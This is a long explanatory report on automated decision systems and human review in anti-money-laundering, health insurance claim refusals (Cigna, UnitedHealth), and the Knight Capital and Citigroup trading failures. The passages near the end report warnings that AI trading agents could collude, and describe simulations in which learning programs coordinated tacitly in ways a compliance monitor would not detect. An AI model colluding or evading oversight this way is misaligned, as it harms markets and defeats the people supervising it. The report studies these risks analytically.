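OCBC's system is more informative than most tests because analysts used it on real customers. A statistical model scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week for signs that the customer is a money mule, and three full-time analysts can investigate about 100 of them. For each alert, a language model turns the ten factors that most affected the score into a short explanation, and the analysts make the final decision.

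In the first month, analysts confirmed 89% of the alerts, up from 61% under the old rules. Monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302, so confirmed mules roughly doubled, from about 129 to 269. That is strong evidence that the new ranking found more real cases, although it comes from one month at one bank and the bank's own staff wrote the study.

The number of missed cases is much less certain. In backtesting, about one in five actual mules scored too low to reach an analyst, but Zhang and colleagues could calculate this only from reviewed cases. If one in 200 of the roughly 25,000 cases that analysts don't see each week involved a mule, that would be about 125 missed cases a week, more than the analysts confirm.

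The 89% may also be a little too high. Before deciding, analysts read an explanation of why the customer looked suspicious, which could have made them more likely to agree. OCBC could test this by withholding the explanations from a random sample of alerts. Evaluators gave the chosen language model 4.2 out of 5 for factual accuracy on 20 confirmed cases, but only 2.9 for completeness. The models sometimes exaggerated a factor's importance tenfold. Analysts said the explanations made alerts easier to assess, but the fraud analysts in the earlier experiment felt more confident in their decisions with explanations and caught no more fraud.

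### Does automation free analysts for real cases?

The usual argument for automation is that it lets analysts spend less time on false alerts and more on real investigations. OCBC's results support this, since three analysts confirmed far more mules once a better model chose their cases. *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025), a review of earlier research, cites a test at DNB, a Norwegian bank, in which a model cut manual reviews by 51% while detecting 80% of suspicious cases. Whether that was an improvement depends on how many of the other 20% the analysts would have caught by reviewing everything.

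The argument also depends on the bank using the saved time for investigations. TD's managers considered it an accomplishment to keep their programme's costs flat, and a bank with that attitude could just as easily use automation to cut staff. But TD refused to monitor more payments partly because it didn't want more alerts. In 2023 it estimated that it would need almost three times as many compliance staff to handle the alerts from its new system. Cheaper review would have weakened that excuse. For a bank in TD's position, automation may help far more by making it affordable to monitor payments it has been ignoring than by clearing existing alerts faster.

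More accurate alerts also change the mistake an analyst is likely to make. An analyst who sees that only 7% of alerts are true gets used to closing them and may miss a launderer. If 89% are true, the analyst gets used to confirming them and may overlook the 11 customers in every 100 who are innocent. OCBC's model gives higher scores to older customers, perhaps because criminals find them easier to recruit. An elderly customer who makes unusual but honest payments could therefore be flagged and then reviewed by an analyst who has just confirmed eight or nine alerts in a row.

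## What court files and investigations show about insurance claims

When health insurers refuse to pay, patients get a letter and often a bill, and some have sued. Their lawsuits have produced detailed accounts of how insurers' doctors sign off on refusals. These accounts differ in how much they prove, because a complaint contains only allegations, and the insurer's written answer admits some of them and denies the rest. When an insurer asks a judge to dismiss a case early, the judge generally assumes that the allegations are true and decides whether the alleged conduct would break the law. Patients can therefore win that ruling without proving what happened. Neither of the two main health insurance cases had reached trial by autumn 2026.

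### Cigna's batches of refusals

In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a system called PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis") at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. PxDx was closer to a fixed rule than to a statistical model. It checked the codes on each bill against Cigna's list of the diagnoses it would accept for each test or treatment. If the codes matched the list, the software could approve payment automatically. If they didn't, it proposed a refusal and sent it to a medical director, a doctor who works for the insurer.

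Former employees said the doctors signed these refusals in batches without opening patient files. One former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time". According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in two months, which would have taken about four years of full-time work at four minutes each.

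Most of the claims were for tests and treatments that cost a few hundred dollars. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency, and Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not "medically necessary". When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, partly because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which would have been hard to document without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read his medical record and found the test justified.

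Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment, and that a refusal did not stop anyone from getting care because the reviews took place after treatment. In its formal answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) admitted using PxDx to determine whether certain services were medically necessary, but denied that PxDx was an "algorithm". In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides set out their positions, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but did not offer another. It said its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim".

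The two sides disagree more about how carefully the doctors reviewed claims than about what information they had. Cigna's description does not mention the patient's medical record. A doctor who saw only the codes could have noticed that the software had misapplied Cigna's policy, but even in ten minutes could not have found the facts that justified van Terheyden's test. The missing record may therefore have mattered more than the 1.2-second review time, which attracted most of the attention.

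### A medical director who "pushes the button"

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023 (*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*). They alleged that their health plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna replied that it had kept this promise, because the patients themselves said that doctors used PxDx.

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that argument in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The judge assumed that he had to defer to Cigna's reading of its own plans, but still held that the plans did not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He firmly distinguished a signature from a decision, but he was interpreting the plans' wording and made no finding about how Cigna's doctors worked.

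The judge concluded, in Cigna's favour, that PxDx had not reviewed the claims of three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named. The judge relied on a Cigna medical officer's statement that patients always received a particular kind of letter after a PxDx refusal, and that these three had received none. The three had no evidence to the contrary. Patients and their lawyers evidently find it hard to tell which process produced a refusal.

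The judge also dismissed every claim for unpaid benefits, because the patients had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. Cigna later described this as a finding that nothing in the plans prohibited a system like PxDx, which is hard to reconcile with what the judge wrote about pushing the button. The surviving claims are that Cigna breached its duties to plan members and violated California's unfair competition law.

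By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The parties proposed a deadline of 29 October for the patients to ask to represent everyone in a similar position. Written arguments on that request would run until March 2027. A similar case against Cigna is under way in Connecticut.

### An estimate of when a patient will leave

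Patients and the estates of deceased patients filed *Lokken v. UnitedHealth* in Minnesota in November 2023. The case involves much more expensive care. The patients belonged to Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers provide Medicare benefits. Medicare is the federal health programme mainly for older people. After a hospital stay, some patients need daily nursing or rehabilitation in a skilled nursing facility. A UnitedHealth subsidiary, naviHealth, reviews whether the insurer should pay for this care and for how long.

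Its staff use a tool called nH Predict, which draws on data about past patients. It estimates how long a patient will stay, how much function they will regain, how much therapy they will get and how much help they will need afterwards. The dispute is over whether staff treat the estimated length of stay as a forecast or as a limit.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes a two-level process. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve care but may not refuse it. They refer doubtful cases to one of about 122 medical directors. The insurer says these doctors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient and do not rely on nH Predict.

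The patients, by contrast, allege in *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026) that the estimates determined coverage in practice and that the company disciplined or dismissed staff who departed from them. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* recounts a report by STAT, a health news organisation, that managers set a goal of keeping stays within 1% of the days the tool projected. For a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours, so the goal left staff almost no room for judgment if it applied to each patient. Individual stays could still have varied a good deal if it applied to an average over many patients.

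Even by UnitedHealth's account, nH Predict can affect a case before any doctor sees it. Coordinators use it to help schedule checks on whether a patient still qualifies, although they have the final say over the dates. If each check had a 5% chance of wrongly ending the stay, to use an invented figure, a patient would have about a 10% chance of wrongly losing care over two checks and about a 19% chance over four. The tool could therefore increase wrongful refusals by leading coordinators to schedule more checks, even if the doctors never looked at its estimates.

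### What the UnitedHealth case can settle

In February 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them (*Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2025). Two contract claims survived because UnitedHealth's plan documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" made the decisions. The judge also excused the patients from first completing Medicare's appeals process, according to DLA Piper's *Lawsuit over AI usage by Medicare Advantage plans allowed to proceed* (2025).

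The court will therefore rule on whether UnitedHealth kept its promise about who decides claims, not on whether each patient needed more care. The Cigna case is now similarly limited, so both cases could end without anyone learning how many refusals were wrong.

*Order* (2026), issued in March 2026 by the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on whether it designed nH Predict to replace doctors' judgment, what savings it expected, and how its internal AI review board oversaw the tool. UnitedHealth must also produce records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about this care. The documents may reveal more than the verdict. The staff records should be the best test of the central allegation, because they could show whether staff were penalized for disagreeing with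 the software. The order does not require the insurer to disclose the source code, and it does not settle whether UnitedHealth used the tool to decide coverage.

At a hearing on 1 September 2026, the court let UnitedHealth add a defence based on the "filed rate" doctrine, which generally stops courts from second-guessing prices that a regulator has approved. The patients' deadline for naming expert witnesses moved to 14 October, according to the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026).

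### Refusals of care after a hospital stay

In October 2024 the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Refusal of Recovery*, a report on UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. It examines how they use prior authorisation, in which the insurer must approve care in advance, especially for care after a hospital stay. The three insurers cover 60% of people in Medicare Advantage plans, according to LeadingAge's *Senate Report on MA Plans Reveals Troubling Data*.

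UnitedHealthcare refused 10.9% of these requests in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Medicare Advantage plans 'intentionally using prior authorization to boost profits'*. In 2022 UnitedHealthcare and CVS refused such care at about three times their overall refusal rates, and Humana at more than 16 times its own. UnitedHealthcare replied that the report mischaracterised its practices and ignored Medicare criteria that require closer scrutiny of such care. The department's inspector general has since published findings on the same subject, which two senators wrote "closely track" the 2024 report, according to the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal and Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*.

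The patients in the UnitedHealth case cite the Senate figures as evidence against nH Predict. In those figures, the refusal rate was 8.7% in 2019, the year naviHealth began this work for UnitedHealthcare, and more than doubled in three years. The timing suggests a link but does not show that the tool was responsible, because UnitedHealthcare was automating several other parts of the process in the same period and the pandemic disrupted hospitals and nursing facilities. The figures are also for requests for advance approval, while most of the named patients complain that the insurer stopped paying for care they were already receiving.

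A refusal rate also doesn't show how many refusals were right. Medicare pays for a skilled nursing facility only if the patient needs skilled care every day and, as a practical matter, can get it only there. Some of the additional refusals may have applied that rule correctly. The patients respond by citing a statistic about appeals.

### Why successful appeals do not give the error rate

According to the patients' complaint, more than 80% of the prior authorisation refusals that people appealed were reversed. Those cases may not be typical of all refusals, because very few people appeal. Federal data show that US health insurers refused more than 49 million claims in 2021 and that customers appealed about 0.2% of them, according to PBS. Cigna estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal.

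Suppose an insurer refuses 10,000 claims. Patients appeal 500 of them, or 5%, and win 400, or 80%. Assume also that every appeal reaches the right answer. The records then prove that at least 400 refusals were wrong and at least 100 were right, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 4% to 99%. It depends on who appeals:

| Refusals that were wrong | Wrongly refused patients who appealed | Correctly refused patients who appealed |
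|---|---|---|
| 500 (5%) | 80% | 1.1% |
| 2,000 (20%) | 20% | 1.3% |
| 8,000 (80%) | 5% | 5% |

The insurer's records are identical in all three rows. The success rate of appeals equals the error rate only in the last row, where people with weak cases are as likely to appeal as people with strong ones. That seems unlikely, since a patient whose doctor is sure of the diagnosis has more reason to appeal. But the first row is also hard to believe, because it requires that four in five wrongly refused patients appeal. Many people would pay a bill of a few hundred dollars to avoid the trouble, and a very sick patient in a nursing facility may not be able to appeal.

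Real appeals don't always reach the right answer either, and Van Terheyden lost his first one. In other cases a doctor sends records the insurer had never seen, and the insurer reverses a refusal that was reasonable on the information it had. Cigna says its medical directors overturn refusals when they receive such information. That may be a fair defence of the individual medical director, but it is less convincing as a defence of a process that doesn't ask for the records before deciding.

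An insurer could estimate its error rate by drawing a random sample of refusals, whether or not anyone appealed, and having independent doctors review the full medical records. If the doctors found 80 of 400 refusals wrong, the estimated error rate would be 20%, give or take four percentage points. None of the court rulings so far requires this.

### Extra scrutiny for some homeowners

Software can also harm customers without denying their claims. In *Huskey v. State Farm*, filed in Illinois in December 2022, Black homeowners allege that State Farm's automated screening sent their insurance claims for extra checks more often than those of white homeowners. They say this meant more paperwork and longer waits for repairs. Their evidence included a survey of about 800 State Farm customers. In September 2023 the judge dismissed part of the case but allowed one claim under the Fair Housing Act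 to continue. This was again a ruling on allegations, and State Farm denies discriminating.

In this case, human review is part of the alleged harm. If the software sends some claims for quick payment and others to an investigator, the investigator sees only the second group. Even an investigator who treats each of those customers fairly could not tell whether the software had selected too many Black homeowners. The company would have to compare the claims it sent for review with the ones it paid quickly to find out.

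### Laws that require a doctor's decision

California responded to the health insurance disputes with SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect in January 2025. It allows only a licensed physician or another qualified clinician to refuse or change care on grounds of medical necessity. If an insurer uses AI, an algorithm or another software tool in these reviews, the tool must use the patient's own medical history and circumstances, not only data about groups of patients. Because the law also covers other software tools, an insurer would gain little by denying, as Cigna does, that its system is an algorithm.

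Other states followed with different wording:

| State | In force since | Rule for refusals on medical grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | September 2025 | An automated system may not make the decision, even in part |
| Nebraska | January 2026 | AI may not be the sole basis |
| Arizona | July 2026 | A medical director must review each one and use independent judgment |

Nebraska's rule has the same weakness as the word "solely" in European data protection law, because an insurer can argue that a doctor's quick signature provides a second basis for the decision. Arizona's rule is harder to satisfy with a batch of 50 signatures. The Texas rule looks the strictest, but an insurer could still say that its software only sorts the claims and that a doctor makes every decision. None of these laws sets a minimum time for a review, and the insurance commissioners' bulletin described earlier does not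 define an adequate review.

State laws also do not protect many of the patients in these disputes. Federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans, and states generally cannot regulate health plans that large employers fund themselves. California's law would therefore not have helped most people in the position of the *Lokken* plaintiffs.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

While states were restricting automated refusals, Medicare began testing AI in its own reviews. Its WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) pilot started in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and is due to run for six years. It applies to traditional Medicare, the government-run programme, which has required far less prior approval than the private plans. Technology companies use AI to help review requests for selected treatments, such as skin substitutes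 for wounds and implanted nerve stimulators, but only a licensed clinician may refuse a request.

The companies earn a share of the spending that their reviews prevent. Medicare adjusts the payment for the quality of their work, but the basic incentive is still to refuse requests. If a company refused 1,000 requests, 200 of them wrongly, the savings would include the money from all 1,000. Lower spending under the pilot would therefore not show that the clinicians were catching the software's mistakes. To find out, Medicare would need to have other doctors re-examine a random sample of the refusals.

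### A doctor's decision in four minutes

The history of PxDx suggests that requiring a doctor's involvement may not change much if insurers can still decide how much time the doctor gets. Before SB 1120, California already required a physician or other competent clinician to make medical refusals, and the patients suing Cigna rely on that older rule. Many other states also expected doctors to review such refusals. Cigna had a doctor sign each PxDx refusal, and a former official said its lawyers had approved the idea. If the allegations are true, doctors signed these refusals with little review despite the older rule.

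Doctors may also be short of time when they do open a file. Cigna's internal dashboards for early 2022 listed four minutes for a prior authorisation and four and a half for a hospital discharge decision, according to a ProPublica report republished by PNHP, a doctors' organisation. Debby Day, a former medical director at Cigna, recalled colleagues telling her, "We can't do these cases in four minutes."

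A legal minimum review time might not help much, because time spent is as poor a guide to the quality of a review here as it is for loan refusals. Regulators could probably achieve more by enforcing existing standards. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would struggle to meet the state's requirement for objective and flexible review. Regulators may be able to tell from an insurer's logs whether its doctors opened the medical records.

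### Paying without a review

Insurers don't need a doctor to approve a claim, and automatic approval can make sense for small bills. Before 2014, Cigna paid every claim for a certain nerve test without looking at the patient's file. It then considered adding the test to PxDx, which it estimated would lead to more than 17,800 refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. Former executives said an ordinary refusal, in which a nurse and a doctor review the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. At that cost, a proper review would have been more expensive than the claim it saved, so the refusals made financial sense only if doctors spent almost no time on them.

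If a regulator had insisted on a real review of each claim, Cigna might well have gone back to paying for the test. The insurer, or the employer funding the plan, would have paid for some tests that patients didn't need, and members might eventually have paid slightly higher premiums. But no patient would have received an unexpected bill because of a mistaken refusal. Automatic approval invites abuse, since clinics can learn which diagnosis codes get a claim paid, but an insurer can check a sample of paid claims afterwards and try to recover money from clinics that cheat.

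This solution works less well for expensive care. Some patients in the UnitedHealth case say they paid up to $70,000 themselves to continue treatment, according to the Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*. An insurer is unlikely to approve bills that large automatically, and it can easily afford to have a doctor spend an hour reading the record before it refuses one.

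## Trading failures that unfolded before staff could stop them

An insurance claim can wait an hour while a doctor reviews it, but a trading program can send thousands of orders in the time it takes someone to read one. Regulators often publish a detailed account when such a program goes badly wrong, so these accidents are some of the best evidence of what happens when software acts faster than people can respond. Two of the best documented, at Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022, involved ordinary trading software rather than AI.

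### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. Its router, SMARS, was a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the case brought by the SEC, the US securities regulator, describes what went wrong. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

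The trouble began with code that Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. This code, called Power Peg, sent out small orders until a counter showed that they added up to the customer's full order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't check whether Power Peg still worked. After that change, Power Peg would have kept sending orders even after the customer's order was filled, but Knight was no longer using it.

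In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once activated the old code. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the work, and nobody checked it. When the market opened on 1 August, the setting started the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

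Power Peg generated millions of orders from 212 customer orders. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, about 1,500 trades a second. It was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it didn't own. Knight lost more than $460 million on these positions, an average of about $10 million for each minute the program ran. The loss didn't build up at a steady rate, because it also depended on the prices at which Knight could close the positions.

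### Unread warnings and a harmful fix

Knight's staff had a chance to prevent the loss. Between about 8:01 that morning and the market open at 9:30, an internal system sent them 97 emails about a "Power Peg disabled" error. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Senior staff saw large positions building up when the market opened. The account holding them had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. The monitoring screen didn't show the limit and lagged when trading was heavy. Because the account held positions from several sources, staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones were coming from.

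If the positions grew at a steady rate to their final $6.65 billion, they passed $2 million in less than a second. A hard limit, which software enforces without human approval, would have worked even if it were much higher. A limit of $100 million for the whole firm would have stopped the orders after about 40 seconds, at 1.5% of the final position.

Staff looked for the cause while the router kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Power Peg was still on those servers, so new customer orders activated it there too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. In terms of the earlier formula for losses before a stop, staff seem to have noticed the problem early and spent most of the time working out what to do.

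Staff could not realistically have approved each trade, since 4 million approvals at 30 seconds each would take more than 33,000 hours. But checking eight servers would have been a small job, and the SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have prevented the event.

Knight's formal sign-off on its controls had not helped. In March 2012 its chief executive signed the annual certification that the SEC requires, without noticing a mistake in the wording. The certification stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, when it should have stated that the controls themselves complied. Eight senior employees had signed supporting statements, in a report with a similar mistake. The reviews behind the certification also hadn't covered what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

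### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

At Citigroup's London trading firm, a trader meant to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the dollar value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the software created a basket of orders worth $444 billion. The FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises large banks, investigated.

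| Step | What happened | Value left |
|---|---|---|
| Order entry | Software creates orders in 349 stocks | $444 billion |
| Warning list | Trader dismisses the warnings, but hard limits cancel 58 orders | $196 billion |
| Final confirmation | Trader clicks "OK" | $196 billion |
| Entry to the trading algorithm | Software rejects seven orders because of missing data and closed markets | $189 billion |
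| Trading begins | Software suspends 242 orders | about $25 billion |
| 14 minutes later | Trader cancels the rest | $0 |

Software stopped about $418 billion of the basket, or 94%, before anyone intervened. By the time the trader cancelled the rest, the firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares. An index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the PRA £33.9 million.

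The trader had sent the remaining orders to an algorithm that spread the sales over the rest of the day. An algorithm designed to sell as fast as possible would probably have sold much more in those 14 minutes and could have done far more damage.

### How 711 warnings failed

The warning list contained 711 messages, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the PRA, 65 were about hard limits and the rest were warnings that the trader could dismiss all at once with one button. A trader involved in a smaller incident in 2020 had said that such pop-ups appeared frequently, which may have made it easier to treat this one as routine.

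The most useful warning, about the total value of the basket, was at the bottom of the list. Because market data were missing, the warning was only that the software couldn't find the value.

The trader then accepted a final confirmation box showing a single total of about $196 billion, roughly 3,400 times the intended amount, so the length of the list doesn't explain this mistake. The missing data may also help explain it. The trader had already checked a field that normally showed the value of the basket. Without a price, the software multiplied the 58 million units by −1, so the field showed −58,000,000, which was the number the trader had typed with a minus sign added. The trader expected a value of 58 million, so this check seemed to confirm the order.

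Two hard limits were missing, and either would have stopped the entire basket. The first was a limit on the basket's total value. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, and by 2022 it was $4 billion. The second would have blocked orders that were too large compared with a stock's normal daily trading. The London desk applied this limit to orders sent straight to the market, but not to those that passed through the algorithm. A third control, which suspended a stock after a large price move, was too loose. Staff had raised its threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020 because of the pandemic and had not reviewed it since.

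The people monitoring the trades did no better than the trader. The usual team was on leave, and the desk covering for it didn't escalate 284 alerts about large orders. As the market fell, that desk phoned colleagues and searched the news for the cause. A second team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders.

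The trader found the error by chance at 09:07 while checking that a colleague had booked another trade correctly. It then took less than four minutes and several attempts to cancel the orders.

### What the two accidents have in common

Knight had no human approval step for the orders, while Citigroup had two and both failed. Knight most needed a quicker decision to disconnect. At Citigroup, staff took about ten of the 14 minutes to notice the error, so a clear alarm would have helped more than a quicker decision.

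Knight and Citigroup both already used the missing control elsewhere in the firm. One of Knight's trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when they breached their profit-and-loss limits, and Citigroup had its basket limit in New York. A firm can therefore have a good control and still suffer the accident it was meant to prevent, because nobody has checked which desks and systems it covers.

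Earlier incidents had given both firms reasons to check their trading controls. In October 2011 Knight lost nearly $7.5 million after a desk accidentally traded on test data. It fixed that problem without asking whether other systems could also send mistaken orders. At Citigroup, internal auditors reported in 2020 that nobody monitored how traders overrode soft limits. In May 2021 the firm sent an exchange about 600 orders a second for a single stock, and it generated more than a million before staff stopped them. When staff had switched off a redundant check months earlier, a software bug had also disabled the check for duplicate orders. Without that check, the firm's monitors received no alert, and the exchange found the problem first.

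### Pre-trade limits, kill functions and circuit breakers

The SEC adopted the relevant US rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010, before the Knight accident. It requires brokers to have controls reasonably designed to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, are clearly the wrong price or size, or appear to be duplicates. Brokers must also review these controls regularly. Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case brought under the rule, according to the SEC (2013). In *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, the law firm WilmerHale told other brokers to have controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally.

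Hard limits work best against extreme mistakes. After the accident, Citigroup gave its London desk a $4 billion limit on baskets and cut the limit for each stock from $2 billion to $250 million. These changes would have stopped the $444 billion basket. But if a trader typed $580 million instead of $58 million, the basket would probably pass both limits, leaving only a warning to stop it. A much lower limit would catch that mistake but also block large orders that customers wanted.

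Since January 2018, the EU has also required firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill function" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every exchange they use. The UK kept this requirement after leaving the EU. Someone must still decide to use the kill function. It can't reverse completed trades, so it would have been little use to Knight unless staff had also stopped the router from sending new orders.

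Exchanges have circuit breakers, which pause trading after a large price move. In the United States, all share trading usually stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% or 13% in a day, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20%. Separate rules pause trading in individual stocks. European exchanges mostly rely on pauses for individual stocks.

A market-wide circuit breaker protects the market but may not help the firm that made the mistake. Knight was buying some stocks and selling others in nearly equal amounts, so the effects on a broad index would largely have cancelled out. But 37 stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading in them. Pauses for individual stocks are better suited to this kind of error, but they begin only after prices have moved.

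### When stopping the system does harm

A stop control can itself cause damage. At a February meeting of bankers, technologists and academics, recorded in the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), some members worried that a kill switch could disrupt critical functions. They gave the hypothetical example of a switch that shuts down one system but also holds up payments across the financial system.

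The risk of disrupting customers is a good reason to make stop controls narrow, but a much weaker argument against having them at all, since a firm without one may have to improvise a broader shutdown. Knight's router carried about 1% of trading in US shares, and the whole firm about 10%. Disconnecting the router would have inconvenienced some customers, but far fewer than shutting down the firm. A bank whose payment system shares software with a faulty trading agent may not be able to stop the agent alone unless it separates the two in advance.

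Consortium members also said that AI agents could shorten the time available to escalate a problem or use a kill switch. Some asked whether this differed from ordinary algorithmic trading. Others replied that AI is less predictable and can operate on a different scale. Predictability matters for testing because an AI agent might pass a test and behave differently the next day. Power Peg did the same wrong thing every time, so a single test in 2005 would probably have revealed the fault.

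### Many agents trading at once

*Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026) reports that trading firms have so far mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. The UK survey found that few firms expect agents to execute trades within a year. The concern is what would happen if many firms started letting agents execute trades at the same time.

Each firm's limits apply only to its own orders. Suppose AI agents at 50 firms react to the same news, and each sells $28 million of European shares. Together they would sell $1.4 billion, as much as Citigroup sold by mistake, but no single sale would trigger even the $100 million basket warning on Citigroup's desk. A person approving one of these sales would see a sensible order, because only the combined amount is a problem.

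Even without AI, investors can move markets by reacting in similar ways. In its November 2026 stability report, the Bank of England said that hedge funds in many government bond markets were using borrowed money for similar strategies. Its market contacts indicated that such funds had helped push up French borrowing costs as they cut their positions. AI agents could make similar reactions faster or more common, particularly if many firms rely on the same few models.

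According to Business Quarter, the report warned that agents could also speed up movements of deposits and investments, leaving banks and regulators less time to respond, even if every agent did what its owner wanted. It called for safeguards to grow as firms give their agents more authority. Firms will also need to know which agent started a transaction, for whom, and with what permission. Without that information, staff could again see positions on a screen and have no quick way to find their source, as happened at Knight.

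The Bank's public warnings have become more pointed. Les Commons, in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*, reported that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, told MPs in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets. Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reported that by November 2026 Hall was warning that trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and threaten liquidity (the ease of finding someone to trade with). This doesn't contradict his earlier statement, which described only the risk at the time. Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* covered an earlier speech in which Hall also raised the danger of collusion and said that heads of trading would be held responsible if things went wrong.

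Trading programs can collude without communicating. The economists Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated programs that learned by trial and error. They came to trade less aggressively than competitors would, which kept their profits high, although nobody had programmed them to cooperate. In some simulated markets, they learned that trading aggressively would provoke the others to do the same. In noisier markets, they all gave up aggressive trading because it sometimes lost money by chance. A compliance officer looking for suspicious messages between the programs would find none, and each order on its own would look cautious.

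These results come from simplified markets and may not carry over to real ones, or apply equally to language models. The European Central Bank compared agents based on language models with programs that learn by trial and error. The language models coordinated less but were harder to predict, according to Digital Watch's *European Central Bank examines systemic risks linked to AI-driven finance*. That would make herding less likely but limits harder to set in advance. The BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) announced a further test in June, in which central banks will watch language-model agents manage portfolios in a simulated market.

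### Lending and claims

At both Knight and Citigroup, figures showed within minutes that something was wrong, even if staff were slow to act on them. A lender that wrongly refuses 100 good applicants a day has no such figure, because its loss is profit it never earned. An insurer's wrong refusals save money at first, so a fault can even look like good performance.

The most useful lesson for them may be to compare what goes into a system with what comes out. The SEC criticised Knight for not having a control that compared orders leaving its router with those entering it. Such a control would have shown that a few hundred orders had turned into millions. An insurer could compare the number of refusals each rule produces with the previous month's. If an update to a list of diagnosis codes tripled the refusals for one blood test, someone would see it the next day. A rule that had been wrong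 from the start wouldn't cause a jump, so the insurer would still need to check individual cases.

A second check on software changes can also be used outside trading, with almost no modification. One mistaken update to a lending rule can affect thousands of applicants. An hour spent checking the update could prevent more harm than weeks of 30-second reviews of the resulting decisions.

Stopping a trading program is usually safe for the firm because the program sends no more orders. When claims software stops, patients may wait for payment or for approval for treatment, so an insurer has to decide in advance what happens during a stop. It could pay small claims automatically and send urgent requests for care to its clinicians first.

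A US lender has 30 days to answer an application, so it can pause its software for a day on a fairly weak suspicion and do little harm. It can also reopen wrongly refused applications, whereas Knight was stuck with its trades. To find those applications, the lender needs a record of which version of the software decided each case.

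## Controls that do not rely on approving every case

Nobody could have approved Knight's 4 million trades one at a time. Some financial regulators now doubt that people can approve every action of an AI agent either, and are looking for controls that don't require sign-off on each case.

### The dispute over the human in the loop

Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England told central bankers in a speech on 30 June 2026 that a human in the loop for every agent action was "unlikely to be realistic". She was talking about agents that trade and shop. Breeden said customers had so far mainly used shopping agents for recommendations and paid for things themselves, but companies were working to automate the payment too, so that someone could tell an agent to book a holiday. An agent that asked for approval at every step would save its owner little work. Breeden left open how customers would consent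 to a series of payments and who would bear the cost of a mistaken one.

Loan refusals and medical claims did not come up. These decisions can usually wait an hour, so the argument from speed is weaker for them, but the argument from volume still applies.

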